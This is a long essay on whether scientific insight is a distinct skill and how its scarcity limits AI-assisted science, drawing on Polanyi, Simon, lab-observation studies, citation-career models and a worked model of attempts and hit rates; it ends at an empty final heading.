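# Type 3 Skills: Whether Scientific Insight Is a Distinct Ability, and How Far Its Scarcity Limits Each Science

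## Three kinds of scientific skill and the dispute over the third

Scientific insight is the ability to find a question, concept or explanation that a field's usual methods do not lead to. Einstein's work on relativity is the standard example. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether insight is a distinct ability or just what well-trained people achieve with enough tries and some luck. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that discovery rests on knowledge nobody can fully state. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, answered in the 1970s that search is enough to explain discovery.

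The dispute now matters in practice because laboratories use software that reads papers, writes code and plans experiments. If insight is a separate ability that few people have, its scarcity will still limit the pace of research even if machines take over the rest of the work. But machines may supply insight too if it is only the product of experience and many tries.

### The three types

It helps to sort research skills into three types. The names are working labels with no established theory behind them.

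A Type 1 skill is a routine skill that many researchers share and that textbooks and manuals document well, such as standard statistics or programming. In biology, an example is running the same assay (a standard measurement on a biological sample) hundreds of times. *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*, an article in the trade magazine R&D World, quotes Ashu Singhal, president of the laboratory-software company Benchling, on this kind of work. He divides experiments into rough thirds: repetitive assays that a firm should automate in-house, assays that it should send to a contractor, and one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating. His doubt about the last third carries some weight because he sells automation.

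A Type 2 skill is also routine for the person who has it, but it is particular to one laboratory, instrument or problem. People learn it by practice and seldom write it down. The laboratory example is getting a published measurement to work again in a different laboratory. The sociologist Harry Collins documented cases in which the article alone was not enough to do this, and one scientist he interviewed said that what goes into an article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The physicists Georgescu and Narayanamurti retell this in their essay *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* and add a list from the economist W. Brian Arthur: knowing which parameter values to use, what to ignore, and which colleague to ask when something breaks. Some of this knowledge is lost when a postdoc leaves or a technician retires.

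A Type 3 skill, if there is such a thing, is the ability to find what no practised routine leads to. Antoine Lavoisier's work on air is an example. Eighteenth-century chemists saw that lead gained weight when they heated it slowly, although their theory held that heating drove a substance called phlogiston out of the metal. They weighed the solids and liquids before and after a reaction but did not routinely measure the surrounding air, because chemists on the European continent did not think air could enter into chemical combination. Lavoisier thought it could, so measuring changes in its volume was an obvious next step, and the weights could then be made to balance. Weighing the lead more carefully would only have given a more precise figure for the unexplained gain. The example comes from *Artificial intelligence for science* (Battleday and Gershman, 2024), in which two Harvard cognitive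 scientists make the fullest recent case for treating this kind of step as separate.

The closest published scheme is that of the sociologist Zhang (2026), in *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*. He sorts research tasks by how far a person can codify them and how much tacit knowledge they need, and concludes that every stage of a project includes some work to delegate to AI and some to keep. He finds AI agents (programs in which a language model acts over many steps, using files, code and search) strong on speed, coverage and method but weak on "theoretical originality and tacit field knowledge". These weaknesses match Type 3 and Type 2 fairly well, respectively. The scheme is conceptual, and he does not test it.

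### Three claims that often travel together

People who say great scientists have something special may mean any of three things, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

They may mean that some scientists find good questions year after year while colleagues with the same training and equipment do not. Career records could in principle settle this statistical claim, but it does not explain why scientists differ, and typists also show lasting differences in skill.

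They may mean that nobody can write the ability down or teach it. Polanyi called knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words "tacit knowledge", and the usual example is riding a bicycle. Most children learn to ride one, however, so what nobody can write down may still be easy to pass on. Research taste, the skill of judging in advance which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, also seems teachable, though slowly. Battleday and Gershman note that a good graduate adviser teaches students which problems matter, which phenomena are interesting and which explanations count, and that most students need two to five years before they can produce meaningful and achievable problems of their own.

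Or they may mean that insight is a different mental process from ordinary problem solving. Simon and his collaborator Pat Langley disagreed. They held that scientific thinking is ordinary problem solving applied to different and sometimes harder problems, and they wrote programs based on that assumption.

Only the last claim would make Type 3 a distinct kind of skill. Lasting differences between scientists could arise because some learn Type 2 skill faster or have more of it, and Type 2 skill is already defined as hard to write down. A career study could therefore find that a handful of scientists make most of the discoveries even if there is no third kind of skill.

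For the question of what machines can do, whether insight is a distinct mental ability matters less than which discoveries can be made without it. The strong claim is that some discoveries cannot be made with Type 1 and Type 2 skills plus search, however many attempts anyone makes. (An attempt is one try at a discovery, from the idea to a result that shows whether the idea was right.) The weak claim is that the same skills and search can produce those discoveries, but only after many more attempts than they would take with insight.

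### An argument from Plato, and Simon's reply

Polanyi's best-known argument bears on the strong claim and starts from a paradox in Plato's *Meno*. Someone looking for the solution to a problem either knows what they are looking for, in which case there is no problem, or doesn't know, in which case they couldn't recognise the solution if they found it. Since scientists do find solutions, Polanyi concluded that they must have some sense of the answer that they cannot state, and that they use it to recognise good problems and guide their search. He thought that someone whose knowledge was wholly explicit could neither have a problem nor pursue one.

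*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowing and AI-generated science, traces the later exchange. In 1974 Bradie argued that the paradox, as Polanyi stated it, dissolves without any appeal to tacit knowing. Simon replied that a test and a search are enough. For example, someone asked for a factor of 8,051 does not know the answer, but can check any candidate by division and will know that 83 is right on reaching it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell generalized this in 1976. They held that stating a problem means naming a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and that solving it intelligently means using information in the task itself to keep the number of candidates from exploding. They saw "no mystery" in where that information came from.

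The reply resolves the paradox as stated. It also shows that the real disagreement is about where the test for a good answer comes from, since in the arithmetic case somebody has already supplied one. Lavoisier had nobody to tell him that a good theory of heated metals would be one in which the weight of the air made the equations balance.

### Who supplies the problem

Battleday and Gershman build their position on this gap, dividing the work of science into an "easy problem" and a "hard problem". In the easy problem, a scientist specifies a function to optimise by choosing its inputs, its outputs and a way to score the outputs against the truth. Their leading case is predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence. They call such problems easy because everyone can see from the start what needs optimising, even if the engineering is difficult. The hard problem is to formulate the optimisation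 problem. This involves deciding which phenomena a theory should explain (domain specification) and which constraints it must satisfy (constraint specification). Once a scientist has fixed both, the remaining search through theories is an easy problem. They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems".

Their evidence comes from examining how discovery programs work. In 1986 Rose and Langley published STAHLp, a program that rediscovers the role of oxygen. It starts with the chemist Georg Ernst Stahl's belief that mercury consists of phlogiston and calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide). It also starts with a belief from Joseph Priestley's experiments, that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Together, these imply that the calx contains itself plus two other things, and cancelling the calx leaves an equation with nothing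 on one side. The program treats this as an error, lists four possible repairs, and picks the one that disturbs the fewest other beliefs. That repair adds the gas, which is oxygen, to Stahl's equation.

Battleday and Gershman object that the modellers had done Lavoisier's work beforehand. The program's notation let any named substance enter a reaction, including gases, but Lavoisier had to establish that gases could do so. The modellers gave the program two facts out of a mass of conflicting ones, and the evidence that metals other than lead gained weight was inconclusive or even negative. The rule that no equation may come out empty presupposes that matter is conserved, but chemists at the time widely believed that substances could dissipate to nothing. The philosopher David Chalmers and his colleagues made the same complaint about this whole family of programs in 1992.

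This seems right as criticism of STAHLp, but it is weaker as support for the strong claim. It shows that a few programs received their frame from outside, which leaves open whether a search over frames could succeed. Battleday and Gershman write that graduate students formulate new problems "on a regular basis", so the ability to solve the hard problem cannot be limited to a few geniuses. Their account of James Clerk Maxwell also reads rather like a description of a procedure. He restricted himself to a narrow set of magnetic observations, built a mechanical model of them, found that its vortices would rub against each other, added idle wheels and then widened the domain step by step. Battleday and Gershman propose to study such procedures and build them into machines. *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) takes up that programme, adopting their two-part breakdown and looking for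 a computational account of concept formation in theoretical physics. So "hard" here describes something that no system had automated when Battleday and Gershman wrote in 2024.

Later reports from working scientists mostly fit the division. *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (2026) draws it using Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, such as solving a set of equations, and ill-structured ones, which someone must formulate before trying to solve them. The paper calls it unsurprising that experienced researchers report AI falling short at finding problems. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Anthropic's model Claude to produce 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, he judged the results often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable, and concluded that people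 must supply the taste. An ecologist told him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", and then helped turn it into a better model. Schwartz also admits that outside his own field he tends to agree with Claude. People who lack a sense of what is interesting in a field may find it hard to notice that an AI lacks it too.

Scientists already leave some of the framing of research to AI, but how much varies with the stage of the work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When working up a specific research question, they typically brought the question themselves and asked for refinement or criticism. The data, from a company studying its own product, record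 how scientists used the model but do not show whose ideas were better.

Research also has a stage before any question exists. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) describes research as often starting from an anomaly or a frustration, "a tacit sense that something is off", and presents a benchmark for AI assistance at that stage. If that description is right, the input to the hard problem is partly tacit.

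### Lee: agents cannot form hunches from their own experiments

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argues that the obstacle is how current systems learn. His essay *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026) opens with an experiment in which he gave ChatGPT five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012. It could only suggest two other writers as the author. After four more paragraphs, it confidently named Lee but could not point to any feature of the prose that gave him away. Lee infers that language models, like people, have implicit knowledge.

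The argument is that a model acquires nearly all of its implicit knowledge during training, after which its developers freeze its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). An agent working on a long task has only its context window, a working memory of around a million tokens, or word fragments, in the leading models. When that fills up, the software summarises or deletes older material, and the agent relies on notes saved to disk. The investor Marc Andreessen praised this design by saying that "your agent is just its files". Lee sees a weakness in it, because whatever nobody can put into a file is lost between sessions. Human scientists, meanwhile, keep forming hunches as their experimental results come in, and Lee thinks that original ideas develop from hunches.

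Lee compares the arrangement to an office that replaces its worker every week, with each leaving careful notes for the next. A receptionist's job could be done that way, but not a job like his 2010 internship at Google, where he needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database. He acknowledges that a model reads in seconds what takes a person hours and can go through hundreds of cycles in the time a person needs for one, and that agents may make progress on fairly challenging problems that way.

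Lee's "implicit knowledge" is, on the definitions above, mostly Type 2 skill, a feel for one body of material that is gained by practice and never written down. He thinks insights grow out of accumulated Type 2 skill, so he does not need a separate third ability, though by his own account this link is a strong hunch. He also thinks today's agents cannot accumulate such skill on the job. His claim is narrower than Battleday and Gershman's, and also more fragile, because it depends on an architecture that engineers are trying to change. One reader commented under the essay that a model does no better on a user's own task than the written instructions allow, unless the task gets into the next model's training. This suggests a way around the limit, since retraining on a laboratory's results would be a clumsy form of learning on the job.

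Lee's claim can be tested. *EurekaBench* (2026) gives agents initial observations that had challenged experts' understanding of a problem, lets them run repeated experiments in a simulated or programmed environment, and asks them for an understandable mechanism. It grades the mechanism by what it can explain and what insights follow from it, without requiring a match to a complete known answer. Strong results on tasks like these from agents with frozen weights would be evidence against Lee's claim. Weak results would be harder to interpret, because an agent can fail for many reasons besides an inability to form hunches.

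### Tacit knowledge and trial and error

Georgescu and Narayanamurti reach a conclusion like Lee's by looking at the written record. They picture scientific knowledge as an iceberg, with publications above the water, some 170 million of them in one index going back to the seventeenth century. Laboratory notebooks, technical reports and manuals are just below the surface, hard to find and partly lost. The deepest layer exists only in living memory. It includes most knowledge of what did not work, since articles almost never report dead ends. They estimate that somewhat under half of the indexed publications are openly available or come from publishers with known deals with AI companies, and that almost nothing from the bottom layer reaches a model. They think this explains the lack of breakthroughs from AI.

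The essay makes an exception for mathematics, where language models have solved some of the problems Paul Erdős left behind. It attributes this to how fully mathematicians formalise and document their work.

Readers who replied on the site of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, offered another explanation. One wrote that the essay conflates tacit knowledge, which machines can get only if someone records or rediscovers it, with the need for exploration and trial and error. Another suggested that mathematics and programming are no exception; they are fields where a machine can act, see the result and try again. It can run code and see which tests fail, or submit a proof to Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Some of the tacit knowledge develops in this process, so nobody has to write it down first.

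The distinction matters because the two shortages have different remedies. If the problem is unrecorded know-how, the remedy is to record it by filming procedures, logging failures and interviewing technicians. If the problem is too few tries, the remedy is instruments, robots and fast feedback, and even a perfect archive of old failures would help only so far. The two are not fully separate, since people acquire tacit knowledge through failed tries. But the readers' version explains why a field with plenty of tacit knowledge, like programming, could be automated early, and the iceberg account does not. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose measuring their side of the dispute by training one model on only a field's successes and another on its successes and failures, then comparing the two on the same benchmark.

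### The view that there is no third kind

The opposing position is that insight is a large stock of Type 2 skill, plus search and luck. Few writers hold this position in full, but several argue for parts of it.

Oliver Sourbut, in *You can't skip exploration*, breaks research output into three factors: how many experiments people run, how much they learn from each, and how well they choose them. The choice depends on taste, which he defines as a learned feel for the value of information. He argues that taste is mostly domain-specific. An untrained person has no instinct for which experiments on a new material will be informative, and experts who contribute to a second field have almost always gained some familiarity with it first. Some habits do transfer, such as open-mindedness and planning for novelty, and people differ in how fast they acquire taste, which can make it look like a general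 gift. On this account, taste is a Type 2 skill applied to choosing experiments.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, describe much of science as search over huge combinatorial spaces of possible questions, ideas, designs and tests. If questions can be searched for in the same way as designs, the line between the easy and the hard problem becomes less clear. But Agrawal and his coauthors expect human judgment to remain integral to scientific productivity, which puts them somewhere in the middle of the dispute. The blog essay *The Age of the Architecton* goes further on Type 2 skill, predicting that language models will pick up the unwritten tricks of each trade until nobody can tell them from domain experts.

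The role of luck is the hardest part to determine. Those who stress it can point out that great discoverers were often badly wrong elsewhere, but this is weak evidence. Lord Kelvin miscalculated the age of the Earth, and Einstein dropped a term from his equations that physicists later brought back. We would expect such errors to be rarer if insight were an ability to see how things are. However, a scientist who is right one time in five, when colleagues are right one time in fifty, is still wrong most of the time, and the difference in success rates is worth explaining.

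These positions predict different things about the historical and recent cases.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong claim | Some discoveries stay out of reach of routine skill plus search at any number of attempts | One such discovery by a system that has only routine skill, search and what people knew beforehand |
| Weak claim | The same discoveries arrive, after many more attempts than the best scientists need | Routine systems that need no more attempts than the best scientists |
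| Framing is the hard part (Battleday and Gershman) | Machines do well when people choose the data, the vocabulary and the goal, and much worse when they must choose these themselves | Machines that pick problems which experts, not knowing the source, rate as highly as their own |
| No learning on the job (Lee) | Agents fall further behind people the longer a project runs on new evidence; retraining narrows the gap | Agents with frozen weights that draw new explanations from long runs of unfamiliar experiments |
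| Missing tacit knowledge (Georgescu and Narayanamurti) | AI succeeds first where the written record is fullest; training on failures helps a lot | Success in poorly documented fields that happen to have quick feedback |
| Skill, search and luck | Success rises with the number of attempts and with time in the field, and drops when a discoverer changes field | The same people making discoveries in unrelated fields more often than experience and chance allow |

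Lee's position and the view that there is no third kind can both be true. So can the weak claim and either of them.

### A model of attempts and hit rate

A short calculation shows how much the choice between the strong and the weak claim matters. Suppose one attempt at a discovery takes *t* weeks and succeeds with probability *p*, the hit rate, and a scientist keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. Let *E* be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the scientist must start again, so *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. The expected time is therefore *t*/*p* weeks.

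In an invented case, each attempt needs 6 weeks of experiment, 3 of routine work such as analysis and writing code, and 1 of thought. With a success rate of *p* = 0.1, the expected time is 10/0.1 = 100 weeks. If software does the routine work instantly, an attempt takes 7 weeks and the expected time falls to 70. If instead the scientist chooses problems better and *p* doubles to 0.2, it falls to 50. Automating both the routine work and the thinking, with *p* still at 0.1, would only reduce it to 60, because the experiments remain. Doubling *p* saves as much time as halving the length of every step, including the experiments. Spending an eleventh week on thought would be worthwhile if it raised *p* from 0.1 to anything above 0.11.

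This arithmetic underlies the belief that insight limits progress, but it assumes one attempt at a time. If a laboratory or data centre runs *n* independent attempts at once, a round fails only if all of them fail. It therefore succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the expected time is *t*/(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*). With ten attempts at once and *p* = 0.1, the expected time is 15.4 weeks. Doubling *p* now cuts it only to 11.2 weeks, while reducing the time spent on routine work to zero cuts it to 10.7, a slightly larger improvement. Raising the hit rate alone can't bring the time below the 10 weeks that a single attempt takes.

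| | One attempt at a time | Ten at once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (*t* = 10, *p* = 0.1) | 100 weeks | 15.4 weeks |
| Routine work free (*t* = 7) | 70 weeks | 10.7 weeks |
| Hit rate doubled (*p* = 0.2) | 50 weeks | 11.2 weeks |

Running attempts in parallel saves time but uses more resources. A laboratory that runs ten attempts at once uses about 15 per discovery, while a scientist who runs them one at a time uses 10. When each attempt requires a clinical trial or a month on a large instrument, a better hit rate keeps most of its value.

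The weak claim is that *p* is much smaller without insight. If it falls a hundredfold, to 0.001, ten attempts at once take about 1,000 weeks on average, and getting back to 15.4 weeks takes about 1,050 attempts at once. Running that many would be expensive with mice but cost very little for a computer checking proofs. The strong claim is that *p* is zero, so every round fails, whatever *n* is, and the expected time is infinite. So where attempts are cheap, running many in parallel can replace insight unless the hit rate without it is exactly zero. A single success would refute the strong claim, but no number of failures can prove it. A thousand failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a hit rate of about 3 in 1,000.

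All this rests on assumptions that fit real research poorly. One is that attempts are independent. A thousand copies of one model, trained on one literature, may well try much the same thing, and if ten attempts always succeed or fail together, running them at once gains nothing and the expected time goes back to 100 weeks. There is some sign of such crowding among people who use AI. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, in the newsletter Programmable Mutter, discusses an analysis by Evans and co-authors in which AI-enabled research narrowed to a smaller set of more topical questions. The evidence is correlational, so AI may not be the cause.

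The model also holds *p* fixed, which assumes that nobody learns from failure. Suppose instead that each failed attempt raises the next one's chance by two percentage points, from 0.10 to 0.12 to 0.14 and so on. The expected time for one scientist working alone then falls from 100 weeks to about 58, nearly as good as doubling *p* from the start. Sourbut's accumulating taste would raise *p* in this way, and Lee's complaint about agents is in effect that their *p* stays flat. Attempts made all at once also miss this gain, since none of them can learn from the others.

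The last assumption is that somebody can recognise a success. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that in mathematics and program search, where candidates are very easy to check, generating and scoring many of them has improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a Google study that included a survey of over 600 scientists, report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI output.

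Imperfect tests mislead most when the hit rate, *p*, is low. If a test catches every true idea but also passes 5% of false ones, about 69% of the ideas that pass are true when *p* = 0.1, but only about 2% are when *p* = 0.001. At the lower rate, a laboratory that makes up for missing insight with a thousand quick attempts has about fifty false leads for each real one and no quick way to tell them apart.

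## What laboratory observation and career records show about scientists

If insight is a distinct mental process, someone who watches scientists closely should see it happen, or at least find gaps in their ordinary reasoning. For *How scientists think* (1997), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year observing four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university, all run by scientists known internationally for innovative work, and followed 19 projects in them. He found that many of the new ideas came up in weekly laboratory meetings, so he taped the meetings and interviewed the presenter before and after. Because people reason aloud in meetings, he did not have to rely on their later accounts of their thinking, which turned out to be poor.

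### What the tapes recorded

Dunbar and his student Lisa Baker analyzed four meetings of one laboratory and found that surprises were common. The meetings covered 70 experimental conditions. The scientists had expected the results of 22, were surprised by 18, and had made no prediction for the other 30. They spent far more time on the surprises, with 176 exchanges about them and 23 about the expected results, and 12 of the 18 surprises led to a new hypothesis.

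*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-authored, gives a larger count that is less flattering to scientists. It covers 12 meetings from three laboratories, where 223 of 417 results (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions. The scientists blamed the method, such as a wrong incubation temperature, for 196 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for only 27. They followed up 154 of the surprises, and 84 occurred again. For those 84 they gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones.

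That seems a sensible way to treat anomalies when experiments fail as often as these did. Knowing how often a technique fails in one's own laboratory is clearly a Type 2 skill, and changing one's mind after repeated evidence may not require even that skill. Fugelsang and his colleagues also asked 32 students to judge whether a red pill caused happiness. Over the first 30 trials, the students gave strong data less weight when the pill's supposed mechanism was implausible. By 40 trials, that difference was no longer statistically detectable.

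Dunbar found 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, and 97 of them compared one piece of biology with another. The other two only helped to explain a point. Writers on creativity often credit discovery to more far-fetched analogies, such as Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the solar system. To form a hypothesis, the scientists in the meetings usually looked to a different organism, and they often found the comparison mechanically. They sequenced a gene, searched a database for similar genes with known functions, and inferred that theirs might do the same job. These searches produced 31 of the 57 analogies between organisms.

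Groups did much of the reasoning together. In one laboratory, a postdoc giving a talk about HIV drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues limited, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them. In that laboratory, 30% of inferences combined premises from more than one person.

Dunbar was also taping when one laboratory made a discovery. He changed the names of the diseases and cells to protect the laboratory's anonymity. A postdoc was studying two kinds of immune cell in hamsters, one that causes disease in the heart and one that causes it in the joints. He expected each kind to travel to its own organ, but he found both kinds in both places. The director asked what the two had in common. The postdoc recalled a colleague's experiment and suggested a shared chemical modification. Others built on this, noticed that their explanation left some results out, and tried again.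 They had all assumed that whatever brings a cell into an organ also starts the disease there, but now they proposed a separate mechanism for each, and people in the room shouted with excitement. Dunbar asked the postdoc four times over the next nine months how the discovery had come about. The postdoc never recalled the analogies made in the meeting or the part his colleagues had played.

Splitting one concept into two is close to what Type 3 skill is supposed to do. Dunbar argues that the group did it in many small steps, using the same kinds of reasoning they used for ordinary problems. He thinks insight gets its reputation because people forget the small steps and credit the last one.

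Dunbar's tapes are good evidence that a conceptual change can happen this way. They are weaker evidence of what sets the best scientists apart, because he studied only leading laboratories, and an average one might argue in the same way and discover less. Dunbar attributes these scientists' productivity to their choice of topics. They accepted the risk of taking on hard questions that had no ready-made techniques. Battleday and Gershman consider that choice the hard part of science, and the senior scientists had already made it when the taping began.

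Tapes also miss whatever nobody says. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argue that insight involves steps people cannot report, and they quote Einstein's remark that he very rarely thought in words. Dunbar's method cannot capture any such steps. The method does work outside group meetings, though the evidence for this is thin. Trickett, Schunn and Trafton, in *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, recorded two astronomers for 53 minutes and a physicist working alone for 15. A third of the features the astronomers remarked on were anomalies, as were 44% of the physicist's, and all three returned to the anomalies more often than to the expected features.

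*Everyday Scientific Imagination* (Stuart, 2019), a study of two systems biology laboratories, found that people further along in their careers valued imagination more. Perhaps they learn its value through experience, or perhaps people who don't value it leave.

### Puzzles solved in a flash

Laboratory psychologists have tried to measure directly how sudden insight is. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, gave people puzzles traditionally called insight problems. In one, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver must work out when they covered half of it (day 59). Every 15 seconds, solvers marked a line from "cold" to "hot" to show how close the solution felt. According to Simon, people solve problems by comparing where they are with where they want to be and taking steps that close the gap. If they can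 sense the gap closing, their marks should move steadily towards hot.

Warmth ratings rose gradually on algebra problems but mostly stayed cold on insight puzzles until the answer arrived. Metcalfe and Wiebe ranked each person's solved problems by how steeply the ratings had risen, then correlated that ranking with the type of problem. A value of 1 would mean that ratings rose more steeply on every algebra problem than on any insight puzzle, and 0 would mean no relation. The average over the usable records in the second experiment was 0.35, so the difference was real, but the two types of problem overlapped a good deal.

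The students also ranked the problems beforehand by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings predicted their success moderately well on the algebra problems (a correlation of 0.40) but hardly at all on the insight puzzles (0.08, statistically indistinguishable from zero). They expected to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solved 34%. The share of all the students who solved a given puzzle was a far better predictor of whether a particular student would solve it (0.77).

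Metcalfe and Wiebe partly admit a weakness in the result. They write that their criterion for an insight problem "was not well defined", and they had left out puzzles that earlier participants described as a grind. They propose defining insight by the warmth pattern itself, which would make the finding true by definition. The pattern also doesn't always appear when people classify their own solutions as insight or non-insight.

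More basically, warmth ratings record whether people can tell that they are getting closer, not how they get there. Someone who tries each prime in turn on Simon's number, 8,051, has no reason to feel warmer just before the answer than at the start, so blind search produces the same flat ratings and sudden jump as a flash of insight. The experiment does show that some problems give no sense of progress. If many scientific problems are like that, it might explain why scientists describe their discoveries as sudden. But the puzzles took minutes, needed no specialist knowledge, and came from someone who already had the answer, so the problem had been framed before the solver started.

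### Luck multiplied by a personal factor

Career records cover real discoveries by thousands of people, so researchers can use them to test the statistical claim about lasting differences between scientists. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied about 2,900 physicists and samples from other fields. They scored each paper by its citations in the first ten years after publication. Only 5% of the scientists published a paper that reached 200 citations in that time.

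Sinatra and her co-authors found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The physicist Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while the chemist John Fenn did his prize-winning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most scientists have their biggest hit in the first 20 years of their careers because that is when they publish most. When Sinatra's team shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and kept the dates, the timing of the biggest hits did not change.

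Sinatra and colleagues tested and rejected a model in which success is pure luck and every paper is a draw from one common pool. Scientists differ far more than that model allows. They replaced it with *c* = *Q* × *L*, where *c* is the paper's citations, *L* is the luck of the project and *Q* is a number specific to the scientist that stays constant through a career. They report that *Q* also helps to predict Nobel prizes.

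Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log *c* = log *Q* + log *L*, and the fitted variances are 0.21 for log *Q* and 0.93 for log *L*. The personal factor, *Q*, accounts for 0.21/(0.21 + 0.93), or about 18%, of the variance in log citations between papers, and luck, *L*, accounts for the rest. A scientist one standard deviation above the average in log *Q* gets about 1.6 times as many citations from the same project.

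*Q* matters much more for rare successes. On the fitted curves, a paper by a scientist of average *Q* has about one chance in 5,700 of reaching 200 citations. For a scientist two standard deviations above average, the chance is about one in 230, or about 25 times higher. Over 50 papers, the first scientist has just under a 1% chance of producing at least one such paper, and the second has about a 20% chance. So a small steady advantage can look like genius if people only look at the biggest hits. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument based on biologists who have made repeated discoveries.

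The random timing of hits is some evidence against Sourbut's view that research taste keeps growing with practice. If it did, and if taste mattered much for citations, scientists' best papers should tend to come late in the sequence of their publications. Perhaps scientists acquire most of their taste during doctoral training, before the publication record begins.

### What Q might be

*Author Impact* (2020), a survey of ways to score scientists, gives the formula for Q: take the average logarithm of the scientist's citations, subtract the average logarithm of the luck term and exponentiate. Q is therefore a rescaled average of past citations, and calling it ability is an interpretation. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) notes that Sinatra and her co-authors concede this. They did not know how much education or institution affects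 Q, and the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected those.

Type 2 skill could also keep Q stable, since someone who learned an unusual technique as a student would get more out of every project for decades. Money, equipment or a post at a famous university would do the same.

Reputation is the rival explanation worked out in most detail. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) presents a simulation that leaves out talent. It builds on Simkin's earlier work with a colleague, which used misprints that spread through reference lists to estimate that authors copy about 80% of citations from other papers. In the model, 1,000 scientists publish 25 papers each, and the first citations fall at random. After that, authors mostly copy existing citations, favoring scientists who already have many. In more than half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the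 25 most-cited papers, compared with a probability of about 0.2% under pure luck. Simkin also found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the curve for their luck-only model in one figure. After the correction, their Q model still fits better than luck alone, but by much less.

Simkin's model shows that a few people can dominate the top of the list without being better at anything. But his simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so the model doesn't represent careers. If reputation drives citations and builds up over time, later papers should do better than earlier ones. Hits instead come at random points in a career, which is evidence against that explanation. His check on mathematicians gives mixed evidence on whether citations reflect ability. Only 6 of 22 winners (27%) of the Abel Prize, one of the top awards in mathematics, appear in a list of the 100,000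 most-cited scientists, so citations miss many great mathematicians. But that is still a much higher share than the roughly 1% of all mathematicians who are on the list.

Later work supports lasting differences between scientists but casts doubt on a strictly constant Q. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) fits the model to careers outside science and gets similar results, but Sinatra co-authored it, so it is not a fully independent replication. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) agrees with the Q model on differences between scientists but finds that a fixed Q does not capture how impact changes within a career. *Consistency pays off in science* (2022) examined the careers of Nobel laureates and found that the scores that performed best were those rewarding a steady stream of strong papers. Such scores should not do so well if scientists usually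 won the prize because of one lucky paper.

*Top performers and top journals* (2026) fitted a model to the publishing records of 144,314 scientists and found that period and discipline had very strong effects, while the remaining differences between individuals were secondary, though still important. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that forecasts of early-career researchers' future impact from their h-index (a combined measure of papers and citations) are almost completely unreliable. Lasting differences between scientists may exist without showing in their first few papers, since luck accounts for most of what happens to any one paper.

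### When a star dies

Deaths help with some of these problems because they remove a scientist from a field, usually for reasons unrelated to the state of the research. In *Superstar Extinction*, the economists Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with the co-authors of similarly eminent scientists who lived. The bereaved co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss depended more on how close their research topics had been to the dead scientist's than on whether they had worked in the same place.

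That pattern suggests that the stars had been supplying ideas and not only lending their names. But the loss could also be one of Type 2 skill, which collaborators on the same topic would miss most. Alexander Oettl (2012) studied the deaths of immunologists and found that the effect on co-authors depended on how helpful the dead scientist had been, measured by how often other people thanked them in their papers. When a highly productive but less helpful scientist died, their co-authors' output did not change.

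Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how fields changed after the deaths of 452 star life scientists who were still active. The star's collaborators published less in the field afterwards. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more in it, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from outside the field and drew on different literature.

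Measured by papers and citations, the field did not slow down after the star's death, whereas it should have slowed if the star's insight were irreplaceable. Part of the explanation may be that a living star discourages outsiders, so the death removes a source of insight but makes the field more open to other people's. The study can't separate these two effects. It also can't count the discoveries the star would have gone on to make, which are what the strong claim is about.

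### Discoveries made more than once

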